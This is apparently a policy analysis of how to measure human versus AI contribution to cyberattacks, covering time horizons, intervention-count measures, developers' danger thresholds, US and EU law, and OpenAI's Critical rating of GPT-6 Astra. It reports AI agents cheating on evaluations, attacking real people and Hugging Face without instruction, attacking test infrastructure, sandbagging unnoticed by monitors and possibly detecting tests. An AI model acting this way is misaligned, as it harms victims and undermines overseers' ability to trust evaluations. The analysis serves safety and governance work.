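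An agent with the success curve above has an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes, but how much work it leaves for people depends on the length of the tasks. The campaign in the earlier example needs 100 hours of human work, and people are assumed to redo whatever the agent fails to do. If the campaign consists of 400 tasks of 15 minutes each, the agent completes 81 percent of them and leaves people 19 hours of work. If it consists of ten tasks of ten hours each, the agent completes about 10 percent and leaves them about 90 hours.

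A time horizon also doesn't measure campaign compression, because it is based on how long the expert took, not how long the agent took. In one of AISI's tests, Digital Today reported, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a task that could take an expert about 12 hours, which makes it about 69 times faster. The task would have counted the same toward the agent's time horizon if the agent had taken a week.

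By Amdahl's law, a 100-hour campaign that included those 12 hours would still be only 1.13 times faster if people did everything else.

Zero Energy led to a similar confusion. Thesis9 notes that some coverage compared the fastest run's five hours with the five months people had spent on the range. People spent those months building and securing the network, not attacking it. Calculating compression would require a human team to attack the same network from the same starting point.

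*The Customer Is the Builder* states that a horizon of eight hours also doesn't mean an agent can work for eight hours without supervision. The agent may finish the work in minutes or run for two days without making progress.

### Human work that the tests leave out

People do some of an attacker's work before a test starts, and nobody does the work that would follow it.

| Work | In a test | In a real campaign |
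|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Researchers name the target and the goal | Attackers decide whose data is worth the risk |
| Getting in | Researchers often provide access | Attackers find or buy a way in |
| Getting a model | Developers or researchers switch safeguards off | Attackers get past safeguards or use a weaker model |
| Using the result | The run ends when the agent reaches its goal | Attackers sell, read or ransom what they took |

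Some benchmarks specify where in an attack the agent starts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has a separate track that begins after the agent has a foothold and measures how far it can spread from there. This is a sensible way to study one part of an attack, but a high score doesn't show that the agent can carry out an entire attack.

The work that a test leaves out can take longer than the run. Suppose attackers spend 4 hours choosing a company and getting in, the agent runs for 15.4 hours, and the attackers then spend 20 hours reading what was stolen. People account for 61 percent of the total time, but a test would record no human involvement. An agent that took over the reading would reduce the human share more than one that halved the break-in time.

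The attack's human share should exclude the human work of building the range and supervising the run, just as it should exclude OpenAI's preparation of its test in the Hugging Face case. Supervision has become stricter since August, when AISI described an exercise with seven models and 122 runs. In a few of those runs, agents with internet access acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests and then introduced stricter internet controls and live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

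People also have to check how a model succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of its capability tests, so a solved task may show only that the model found a shortcut.

### Success with a limited number of interventions

An unattended test can't measure how much a little human help would add. AISI did not measure this for Zero Energy, though Zorz reports that AISI thought human steering could improve the results. A better test would let people step in and count how often they did.

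Research on protecting office assistants already has a suitable measure. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, studied agents that read emails and web pages, where an outsider might hide malicious instructions. Their system asks a person for approval whenever it can't establish that an action is safe. They define the task completion rate with at most k interventions as:

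TCR@k = tasks completed with k or fewer interventions / all tasks attempted

TCR@0 is the success rate without any human help, and TCR@∞ is the rate when people can step in as often as needed. Unattended range tests measure TCR@0. RAND's rerun with Claude Code came close to measuring it, but a person dealt with hung processes.

Kolluri and colleagues found that earlier studies had compared protected agents' task completion rate without human help (TCR@0) with unprotected agents' rate with unlimited human help (TCR@∞). This made protection seem to reduce task completion more than it did. Comparing a cyber range test run without people to the 2025 espionage campaign repeats the mistake, because the campaign's operators could step in.

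In a hypothetical test, two agents each attack the same simulated network 20 times, and a person helps whenever an agent gets stuck.

| Interventions allowed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 80% | 40% |
| No limit | 80% | 40% |

The agents would score the same in an unattended test, but agent A is much better for an attacker who can spare a little time, because a person can often fix its failures.

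An operator can use the same numbers to judge when helping is worthwhile. Agent A finishes six of its 20 runs alone. If the operator helps once in each of the other 14, four more succeed, so each extra success takes an average of 3.5 interventions, or 35 minutes at ten minutes per intervention. With agent B, 14 interventions produce one extra success, which takes two hours and 20 minutes.

An attacker with thousands of possible victims might not bother to help even agent A. In July, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost an estimated $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but at that price an attacker can abandon failed attempts and try other victims. Spies targeting one particular ministry can't switch victims, so TCR@5 may matter more to them than TCR@0.

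Researchers would have to adapt the measure before applying it to attacks. Kolluri and colleagues count approvals and assume the person says yes, but an operator may also suggest a new approach or do a step by hand. An expert who steps in once to solve the hardest problem contributes far more than someone who only says "continue". A test should therefore record the type of each intervention and how long it took.

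The number of interventions also depends on how the software groups decisions. In one example from the same paper, an agent has to complete ten to-do items from an email. A person can approve each item separately, which makes ten interventions, or approve the whole email once. The agent does the same work either way, but the task would count towards TCR@1 only in the second case.

Kolluri and colleagues also report total interventions, but only for successful tasks, because they expect a person to give up on an agent that is making no progress. An estimate of the time an attacker spends has to include failed runs too. In the example, ten of agent A's 14 interventions were in runs that still failed.

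The helper's skill also matters. If novices and experts each supervised the same agent on the same range, a large gap between their results at a given k would show that the agent still depends on the operator's skill. If novices did as well as experts, the remaining human work would need little expertise, even if it took many hours.

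## Using these measures in release decisions and law

Before releasing a model, AI developers compare its abilities with danger thresholds set in advance. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, and its release may have to wait for them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents describing this practice in 2025. A few jurisdictions have started to require parts of it.

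### What developers' thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Two examples follow: automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, and write working exploits for them, "without human intervention".
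- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

High models need strong safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds include neither operator skill nor speed and have no baseline, unlike its thresholds for some other dangers in the same document. A model is High for biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is a test of operator skill with a fixed baseline. One of the Critical tests for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which is a compression of 5.

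*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that AI could massively boost human attackers before it automates anything. The wording of OpenAI's threshold leaves some room for this, because it introduces automation with "including", so other ways of removing a bottleneck could count. But both of its examples involve automation, and OpenAI doesn't define a bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues define one as any phase that needs at least 10 percent of an attack's resources. Using their definition would make the threshold easier to test.

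In February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework set one cyber threshold at a tenfold or greater reduction in the cost of high-impact attacks. By September 2025, the company had replaced this cost measure with uplift large enough to add expected harm at severe scale. The newer threshold is closer to what matters but harder to test, since researchers can estimate what an attack costs but have to guess how much harm attackers will do with the savings. The current framework, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds a new type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes that change but notes that the company still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

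Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold in 2025 and listed cyber operations as a capability that needed more investigation. Meta's February 2025 framework included the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate network protected according to best practices.

| Developer | Threshold | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Bottlenecks and automation |
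| OpenAI, Critical | Exploits many hardened systems, or attacks them from only a high-level goal | Absence of human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Cost |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds expected harm at severe scale | Uplift and harm |
| Anthropic, 2025 | No formal threshold | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Compromises a well-protected corporate network | End-to-end automation |

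None of these thresholds sets a human share, and none depends on how much AI helps low-skilled attackers.

### What the laws measure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model must have materially contributed to the incident by providing expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting in a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

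SB 53 therefore treats cyberattacks differently from weapons. The definition covers a model that helps a person make a biological weapon, but it covers a model that helps a person carry out a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human involvement. One possible reason is that security professionals legitimately use the same help every day, and other laws already punish criminal hacking. However, those laws don't require developers to assess how much their models would help criminals.

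New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally referred to a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". As amended, it largely follows California's definition.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. It describes this risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by lowering the barriers to entry for attackers or increasing the impact they can achieve. The code therefore covers attacks directed by humans, but it gives no figure for how far the barriers have to fall.

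Developers have to reconcile these rules with their own thresholds. METR (2025) published a template framework that draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53. OpenAI keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the company's own framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws. That framework concerns deaths or grave injuries in the thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is more than a hundred times California's financial threshold.

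### How OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical cyber level, and the company published much of its evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later.

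OpenAI had also taken precautions at the lower level, High, before the evidence was complete. In December 2025, the company was already planning as though each new model might reach that level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The score of OpenAI's models on a CTF exercise had risen from 27 to 76 percent in three months.

OpenAI retired its internal CTF test before testing Astra because models were scoring too high for the results to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists newer benchmarks, but Astra scored 100 percent on one of them, ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different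 one that it recalled. OpenAI then built a version using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. While working on this version, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI also had its own experts supervise Astra as it attacked a widely used browser and an operating system. They could check its work and keep the test safe but couldn't offer ideas or expert knowledge. In the browser test, Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours.

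That request was a human intervention, and it depended on experts noticing a problem that Astra had missed. In the notation used by Kolluri and colleagues, Astra failed the browser test at k = 0 and passed it at k = 1. If the experts spent two hours on the problem, which is a guess, people accounted for about 5 percent of the time. OpenAI was right to accept the result, even though a strict reading of "without human intervention" would rule it out, because an attacker would soon notice that an attack failed against the real browser and could tell the agent so without any expertise. Astra also broke into the operating system within 12 hours, and OpenAI reports no similar correction there.

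In its summary, OpenAI described the threshold more loosely than the framework does, as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". A model could meet that standard even if a person guided every tenth step. The looser standard is arguably a better test.

"Hardened" is just as hard to define. Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This need not contradict OpenAI's finding, because Irregular worked without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents in the expert-led tests. Irregular's results also show how difficult it is to grade targets in advance. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 15 percent of the medium ones and 17 percent of the hard ones. Astra solved 30 percent of the medium challenges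 and 39 percent of the hard ones. If predicted difficulty is such a poor guide to which targets a model can break into, a threshold that depends on hardened targets needs to define "hardened" by specific defences.

OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment". The system card gives numerical thresholds for some biology tests, such as a composite score of 0.75 on one of them, but no cyber score that would count as Critical. Relying on judgment is reasonable when benchmarks go out of date within a year, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI would treat the next model the same way.

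The finding did not prevent Astra's release, but it determined the safeguards. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, trained it to refuse more requests, and added monitoring that can stop a task. When choosing safeguards, OpenAI considered whether Astra reduces the "expertise, time, cost, or operational effort" of an attack. The thresholds don't include skill or speed, so OpenAI considered them only after deciding that Astra had crossed one.

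### Three test cases

The thresholds give different results for attacks equally serious for the victims. To isolate the effect of human involvement, suppose the first two attacks below each cause $2 billion in damage.

| Case | OpenAI's Critical test, read strictly | SB 53's cyber provision | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign with a few human approvals | Doesn't show that the model is Critical | Probably outside | Covered |
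| Novice directing a capable agent | Doesn't show that the model is Critical | Depends on "meaningful" | Covered |
| Unintended attack by a test agent | Could show it, if the targets were hardened | Conduct fits, but harm too small | Covered as loss of control |

In a campaign like the 2025 espionage operation, a person approves a handful of steps and the AI does the rest. OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, so a model could still meet them even if the attacker chose to keep a person involved. OpenAI could test this by running the same attack without approvals. SB 53 defines the risk by how the model behaves in the incident itself, so the approvals could take the campaign outside the cyber provision. An operator who reviews stolen credentials and authorises access to sensitive systems is clearly intervening, even if it takes ten minutes.

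A person with no training might pick a hospital, tell an agent to break into its network, and type "try something else" whenever the agent stops. The novice makes decisions but understands few of them. A court might find that this isn't meaningful oversight, or it might decide that choosing the victim and being able to stop the attack is enough. OpenAI's biology threshold would directly cover the equivalent case because it concerns help for novices. For cyberattacks, OpenAI would have to argue that the model had removed a bottleneck, the shortage of skilled people.

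A test for "no human intervention" is most likely to miss the danger when a little human help greatly raises an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent working alone succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and a novice's occasional prompts raise that to 60. A test without people would find only one-twelfth of the successes that the novice could achieve with the agent. Something like this may have happened in the *Beyond Automation* experiment, where the agent reached the internal network only with human help.

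OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told the agents that broke into Hugging Face to target the company. Of the three cases, this one best fits California's description of a model acting without meaningful human involvement. But the known harm was far below $1 billion, so the incident wasn't a catastrophe under the law.

A capability threshold is also a poor guide to whether a model will attack without instructions. After the incident, OpenAI built tests designed to get models to attack the infrastructure around a task instead of solving it. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra, rated Critical, never did. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show that Astra is reliable in other settings, and Astra may sometimes detect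 that it is being tested. Still, the model with the higher capability rating did better in these tests, so regulators need to know about a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

A law could cover the novice's attack by adapting its own provision on weapons. It could include attacks that the operator could not have carried out without the model, instead of requiring that no person was meaningfully involved. This would be harder to prove, since someone would have to establish what the operator could do alone. It would also cover many more attacks, though California's harm threshold would still exclude all but the largest.

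### The case for the human share

The human share would be a reasonable choice for a regulator who wanted a single number. It needs little explanation, unlike a benchmark score. It also bears directly on the scale of attacks, the concern behind OpenAI's High threshold, because people's time is one of the main bottlenecks that AI could remove.

Measuring human time per success can also remain informative after success rates reach their maximum. Once a model succeeds in every run, its score can't improve, but the human time per success could still fall from an hour to a minute, which would let one person run 60 times as many attacks. OpenAI has to keep replacing its benchmarks, but it could track human hours on the same simulated attack for years.

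### The case against it, and some replies

The most practical objection is that investigators learn the human share of a real attack only after the damage is done, but developers have to decide whether to release a model before then. Developers could measure the share before release by having people of known skill use the model to attack a simulated network and recording how much of the work those people do. OpenAI's experts were already supervising Astra closely enough to log their own time.

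However, just recruiting enough novices for such a trial would take longer than the few days of testing OpenAI needed to reach its August conclusion. A developer could apply provisional safeguards after automated tests, then use a trial with people to decide whether to keep, tighten or relax them. OpenAI wouldn't need a new structure for this, because its framework already separates quick automated evaluations from slower "deep dives", which can include work with human experts.

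Trivial changes in how people take part can also alter the result. Suppose a developer makes its agent ask "Continue?" every ten minutes. A 40-hour attack would then include 240 human approvals, and nobody could describe it as free of human intervention. But if each approval took five seconds, they would total 20 minutes, less than 1 percent of the attack's duration. Active human hours are therefore much harder to manipulate than the number of approvals. "Active" still needs a careful definition, because otherwise a person who only watched the screen throughout could claim half of the combined human and agent hours.

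Attackers have no particular reason to add approvals, since they aren't trying to stay below a developer's threshold. Developers might add them if a law treated supervised attacks more leniently, but they can also add them with good intentions. For example, when OpenAI's monitoring pauses a suspicious task in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. An attacker who approved the action would leave a record of human oversight without making the attack any safer.

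The model could also distort the measurement. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in some tests and found that it could do so without its monitors noticing. An agent that pretended to get stuck would attract more human help and seem less autonomous than it was. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by assuming the highest ability the model might plausibly be hiding. The equivalent for human hours would be to assume the lowest plausible figure.

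A better scaffold can also reduce the human share without any change to the model, so developers could agree on a standard scaffold for comparing models. But attackers will use the best scaffold they can find, and a standard one will soon fall behind. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds available and still treats its results as a lower bound. Testing with both a standard scaffold and the best one would separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. If a new model reduced the human share of a test attack from 20 to 10 percent with the standard scaffold but from 20 to 4 percent with the best one, the model would account for the drop to 10 percent and the better scaffold for the further drop to 4 percent.

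The human share of effort doesn't measure severity, whatever unit is used. Suppose one attack takes an hour of human work per success and costs the victim $5,000, while another takes 200 hours and costs $20 million. The first looks more alarming if attacks are ranked by how little human effort they need, but the second does $100,000 of damage per human hour, 20 times as much. Dividing harm by human hours is a useful correction, though it treats an expert's hour and a novice's hour as equal when there are far more novices.

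Choosing a baseline is also difficult. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. This is sensible for a single decision, because refusing to help achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Repeated many times, it could lead to the "boiling frog" problem that researchers described to Paskov and colleagues, in which small increases in risk add up without anyone reacting. Comparing a new model with currently available tools would show what one more release adds, while comparing it with what was available at a fixed date, like the 2021 baseline for biology, would show the total change.

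### A possible reporting standard

No developer or regulator uses the standard below. It combines measures already used separately in trials, agent tests and developers' frameworks. In the hypothetical example, 20 novices with an agent and 20 without AI each make one attempt on the same simulated network.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Target, defences, start and end points | Company with an active security team, from outside access to data theft |
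| AI system | Model, scaffold, token budget, and whether safeguards are on | Public scaffold, safeguards off |
| Unit | Active human hours, including checking and failed attempts | 18 hours over 20 attempts |
| Success | Successes and attempts | 12 of 20 |
| Human hours per success | Total active hours divided by successes | 1.5 |
| Baseline | The same kind of people with ordinary tools but no AI | 2 of 20, or 80 hours per success |
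| Interventions | Number and type per attempt | Six approvals and three changes of direction |
| Operator skill | Result of a test taken beforehand | No one could complete a basic exercise alone |
| Uncertainty | 95 percent intervals | Success of 36–81% with AI and 1–32% without |
| Harm | Data lost, services stopped and people affected | Records of 50,000 simulated customers |

In this example, AI cuts human hours per success by a factor of 53, but the trial is too small to establish that figure. Combining the low end of one success range with the high end of the other gives a factor between about 10 and about 600. A developer whose threshold was a tenfold reduction could reasonably treat the model as having crossed it, since even the lowest estimate is about 10. If the threshold were a hundredfold reduction, the developer would need a larger trial.

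Running the same test with safeguards on would show how much protection they provide. If human hours per success rose from 1.5 to 60, the safeguards would remove most of the advantage of using AI. If the hours rose only to 2, the model would be nearly as useful to attackers as it is without them. AISI disabled safeguards for its December tests of the Astra models, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect public deployment. Reporting results with and without safeguards would prevent readers from confusing what a model can do with what its public version will do for an attacker.

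Reports on real attacks could use the same items but would have gaps. In the 2025 campaign, for example, Anthropic couldn't have tested the operators' skill or timed a team without AI. An investigator should mark those items as unknown rather than estimate them, and state which parts of the operation the records cover. Readers would then be less likely to mistake a single percentage for a measurement of the whole attack.
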